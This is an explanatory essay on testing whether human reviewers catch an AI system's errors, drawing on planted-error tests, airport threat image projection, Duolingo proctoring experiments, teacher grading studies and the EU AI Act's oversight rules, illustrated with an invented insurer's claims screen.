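| Laboratory test with planted errors | Whether people can catch the errors, and which screen helps more | Whether they still do so when errors are rare |
| Test with the real reviewers at a realistic error rate | How much they catch in something close to working conditions | Whether they behave the same when nobody is testing them |
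| Field trial that assigns screens at random | What the screen changes in actual work | Errors that nobody noticed, unless someone rechecks decisions |
| Continued checks in live work | Whether the result lasts as the staff, the claims and the AI change | What caused a change |

This order assumes that each study is well made. If nobody rechecks the accepted claims in a field trial, the insurer can't calculate a catch rate and would learn more about detection from a careful laboratory test.

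### A pass rule for the claims screen

The insurer should write down what counts as a pass before it sees any results. In the invented example, all 40 reviewers who will use the screen decide 200 claims each. Four of the AI's decisions in each set contain a serious error, meaning one that costs the customer or the insurer at least £5,000. A senior colleague rechecks every rejected decision. The screen passes if

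- reviewers catch at least 80% of the serious errors, and the lower end of the 95% interval is above 70%,
- they reject at most 10% of the right decisions,
- the median review takes no more than four minutes, and
- reviewers with less than a year's experience, taken as a group, catch at least 70% of the serious errors.

If 40 reviewers each see four errors, they have 160 chances to catch one. With a within-reviewer correlation of 0.2, those 160 chances give as much information as 100 independent judgements. A catch rate of exactly 80% then has an interval of about 71% to 87%, which just passes.

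The false-alarm limit keeps reviewers from passing by rejecting nearly everything, and the time limit keeps them from passing by spending half an hour on each claim, which nobody would do at work. The new screen scored earlier would fail this rule because its false-alarm rate was 25%.

The 80% applies to serious errors because Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. The insurer chooses the exact limits. A 10% false-alarm rate means about 98 needless rechecks per 1,000 claims, which at £20 each cost less in total than one missed serious error. The insurer could therefore reasonably allow more false alarms if they came with a higher catch rate.

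### Planted errors in live work

Airports have long used planted errors in live work. Real bombs almost never turn up in passengers' bags, so daily results can't show whether screeners, the security officers who inspect the X-ray images, would spot one. A technology called threat image projection adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-rays of some real bags, usually 1% to 4% of them.

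A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. Otherwise, staff check the bag further. At many airports, under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate have to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

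In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests, but they caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. Detection rates for planted images can therefore show which screeners are better at catching threats, but they overstate how many real threats screeners would catch.

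Comparing individual screeners takes a lot of data. About 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in hit rates reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. When a score affects someone's job, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 threats on average.

The measure also became less informative as hit rates rose. By the end of the study, so many screeners scored near the maximum that reaching a reliability of 0.7 required 189 threats. The screeners may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the projected images, most of which the airport could reuse from year to year.

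Some of the threats projected into X-ray images of bags look fake. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 images for Riz à Porta and colleagues, and about a third had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. A screener who learns to look for fakes might miss a real bomb. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) later found that threats lying at an odd angle to the other items were easier to spot, but the effect on the overall score was small. They estimate that without that flaw, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

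A more worrying side effect, according to Buser and colleagues, is that screeners who only ever encounter fictional threats may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no fictional threat. The airport's data also gave no usable false-alarm rate, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid.

Results from daily use can also show when attention fades. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which hit rates began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high.

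The insurer could copy most of this system. Its software would occasionally replace the AI's decision on a real claim with a wrong decision and a plausible reason for it. After the reviewer decided, the software would reveal the test and return the claim with the AI's original decision for an ordinary review. No letter or payment could go out before the ordinary review.

Reviewers should know that the insurer plants errors, as the airport's screeners did. To measure false alarms, the insurer also needs some claims where experts have already confirmed that the AI is right. Instead of running covert tests, a senior colleague could recheck a random sample of accepted decisions each month for natural errors that differ from the planted ones.

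### What 30 catches out of 50 can show

Suppose the team reviews 5,000 claims a month and the insurer plants a serious error in 1% of them. In the first month, reviewers catch 30 of the 50 planted errors, or 60%. For a catch rate of p on n errors, with z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives the 95% interval as

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

= (0.600 + 0.038 ± 0.141) ÷ 1.077,

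or about 46% to 72%. Even the top of this interval is below the 80% in the pass rule, so the team has clearly fallen short.

But 50 planted errors are too few to reveal a small change. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 the next month, the rise from 60% to 70% could easily be chance, because the margin of error for the difference is about 19 points. Estimating the catch rate to within 5 points would take about 370 errors, or more than seven months of checks.

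The monthly results are even less informative about individuals. Each of the 40 reviewers sees about one planted error a month, so a reviewer would need nearly seven years to see the 100 that Buser and colleagues needed for a reliability of 0.7. The insurer should use these checks to judge the screen and the team, not to discipline individual reviewers.

### False accusations in online exams

Duolingo, which runs an online English test, has planted errors among the alerts its human proctors review. An AI flags test takers whose typing suggests they are copying text from another source. A proctor then watches the recording and decides whether to uphold the alert.

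Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, added fake alerts to 170 past sessions and mixed these sessions into Duolingo proctors' normal work without telling the proctors. The test takers already had their certified scores, so the experiment couldn't harm them. Proctors rejected only 50% of the fake alerts. Duolingo then told proctors not to uphold an alert unless they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. In a second round with 170 other sessions, they rejected 71%.

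This is good evidence about real reviewers at work, but weaker evidence that the new guidelines caused the improvement. The two rounds were five months apart, and no group of proctors kept the old guidelines for comparison.

Rejection rates also differed widely between groups of test takers, which the averages don't show. In the first round, proctors rejected 68% of the fake alerts about Western test takers and 18% of those about Chinese test takers. In the second round, the rates were 87% and 71%. Each group had at most 30 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. An earlier study, *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, found that proctors were less likely to report violations by people of a nationality similar to their own. An insurer should therefore compare catch rates between groups of customers as well as between groups of reviewers.

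Duolingo's usual checks had not revealed the problem. ZenML's *Engineering Human-AI Interaction for High-Stakes Exam Proctoring* (2026), a summary of a Duolingo talk, reports that the proctors scored above 90% on routine measures of accuracy. If routine sessions contain few false alerts, a proctor can uphold most of those false alerts and still score well.

### Why an override rate says little

Counting how often reviewers override the AI is easier than planting errors because it requires no answer key. But like the agreement rate, this rate doesn't show whether reviewers were right. Under Duolingo's old guidelines, proctors rejected 9% of the alerts the AI had really raised, compared with 13% under the new ones. Belzak and colleagues describe the increase as a trade-off, in which proctors became more cautious but also dismissed more valid alerts. The researchers acknowledge that they can't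 tell whether the rejections were right.

The figures are equally compatible with no trade-off at all. Suppose 18% of the genuine alerts were false, and proctors rejected these as often as they rejected the fake ones. Even if they never rejected a valid alert, the override rate would have been

0.18 × 50% = 9% before the change and 0.18 × 71% = 13% after it.

Alternatively, all the genuine alerts could have been valid, in which case every override was a mistake. The override rate is consistent with both explanations.

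An override doesn't always mean that the reviewer thought the AI was wrong. ZenML describes a Duolingo alert for headphones that a hearing aid could also trigger. Proctors answered "no" to avoid penalising the test taker, and the system recorded a detection error even when the AI had correctly found something that looked like headphones. Duolingo now asks proctors separately whether the AI detected the object correctly and whether the test taker broke a rule.

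*How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes a registered trial that will report how often teachers follow the AI when it is right and when it is wrong, as well as the overall override rate. The insurer can report the same measures for claims where it knows the correct decision.

### The label on the advice and the skill of the reviewer

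Duolingo's experiment can't show whether proctors deferred to the AI in particular, because every alert was attributed to it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* separates the effect of the AI label from the effect of the advice itself, but it reports a survey experiment, not a test of teachers' daily work.

Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as either a colleague's or an AI's. The correct mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other, which teachers could easily work out from a checklist showing which of the student's five answers were right. When the suggested mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.39 points with the colleague label and 1.59 points with the AI label.

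Those averages differ by about 14%. The 22% reported earlier is an estimate that adjusts for factors such as the teacher's subject and county. More strikingly, the suggested mark was 3 points too low, and under either label teachers ended up about half that far from the correct mark, even with the right answers in front of them, so changing the label would not be enough to fix the problem.

Reviewers also differ in ability. In *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) compared how people and face-recognition algorithms judge the similarity of faces. According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), nearly 4,000 people took a standard test of face recognition, and the six algorithms generally agreed most with those who scored highest. Dobolyi concludes that organisations should measure their reviewers'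 ability, just as they would measure an AI's.

That advice is sensible, but the study measured agreement about similarity, not whether anyone caught a wrong match. A skilled reviewer who rates the similarity of faces much as the algorithm does might get the same pairs wrong.

### Auditing the errors that people and models share

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals check for shared errors before they adopt a language model. Clinicians write down their diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer, and the model answers the same cases. Evaluators then score both against a reference answer. The proposal includes an invented audit of 1,000 cases:

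| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases. Both are wrong on 1.5%, which is 2.1 times as many. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might refuse to adopt a model if the ratio of observed to expected shared errors is above 1.2.

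That threshold is too strict to be practical. By the paper's calculation, a clinician and a model whose errors are truly independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

Oversight also doesn't require reviewers' errors to be independent of the AI's. In the same example, clinicians working alone are right on 60 of the 75 cases the model gets wrong, or 80%. An insurer whose reviewers did that well would have good reason to keep them, even if they and the AI both got the hardest claims wrong. The share of the AI's errors that reviewers get right alone is more useful than independence for deciding whether to use them as overseers.

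The four counts are still worth collecting, because two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how many of their errors reviewers would recognise. But an audit of people and models working separately may not predict what happens when they work together. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. They recommend repeating the audit with clinicians using the model, and again after any major update. To their knowledge, no hospital has published such an audit of its own cases.

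### Three months of reviewing conversations

Reviewers who can catch errors also need a reason to keep looking for them. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching, each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant and wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved.

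Tutors found the work repetitive and could rarely tell whether their comments made any difference. The researchers used the comments to change the assistant only once, after two months, when they revised its instructions. They also added several features to the interface. Tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. Tutors had these features for only about three weeks, so it is unclear whether the benefits would last.

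A filter like this can make oversight less tedious, but if reviewers choose the most interesting cases, the errors they find no longer show how often the AI fails. An insurer that offers a filter should still assign some claims at random.

The tutors also had no shared idea of what counted as an error. One noticed that they had judged the same kind of behaviour in opposite ways in two chats. Faas and colleagues argue that interface design can't solve this, because someone in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave. They did not measure catch rates, which would have required an agreed standard for errors.

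Oversight may also use up the time the AI was supposed to save. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reports that a British trial of AI marking found a tension between using the tools and keeping academics in control. The trial's initial results suggest that academics may save no time in the long run.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

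Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or prescribes a test with planted errors. Article 14's only numerical requirement is that two people separately verify an identification by a remote biometric system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. Two reviewers may help, but the law sets no standard for how well they must recognise faces.

A European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still in draft. DIN (2026), the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. BSI, its British counterpart, lists the scope in *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector. The scope mentions no test or threshold, and a single minimum catch rate is unlikely to suit both exam proctoring and cancer screening. The final text could matter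 a great deal because companies that follow an officially recognised harmonised standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and exam monitoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The listed uses include risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not household claims, so Article 14 probably would not cover the invented insurer's system.

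### Protection or false assurance

Supporters of required oversight see it as a last line of defence. Gaube and colleagues describe Article 14 as a way to reduce risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. Duolingo's results give this view some support. Even the proctors who upheld half of the fake alerts rejected the rest, and a system without human review would have upheld them all.

Critics worry that a legal requirement makes an unsafe system look safe. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to prevent it. Rigissa Megalokonomou, who worked on the grading experiment, makes a similar point in Monash University's *AI blind spot* about the usual reassurance, "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work".

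That reassurance can do harm if it leads an organisation to accept a worse AI. Suppose the insurer's AI gets 10 of every 1,000 claims wrong, and reviewers catch and repair 60% of the errors, so 4 wrong decisions reach customers. If the insurer relies on its reviewers and switches to a cheaper AI that gets 30 claims wrong, 12 wrong decisions reach customers, which is more than the 10 the better AI would have produced without review.

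The critics have the stronger argument as long as organisations don't have to measure whether oversight works, because reviewers who catch almost nothing can then appear to provide protection. But abolishing the oversight requirement would also remove the protection that good reviewers provide. A better rule would require organisations to report catch rates and false-alarm rates from tests with planted errors. Someone independent would have to choose the errors, since an organisation could otherwise pass by planting easy ones.
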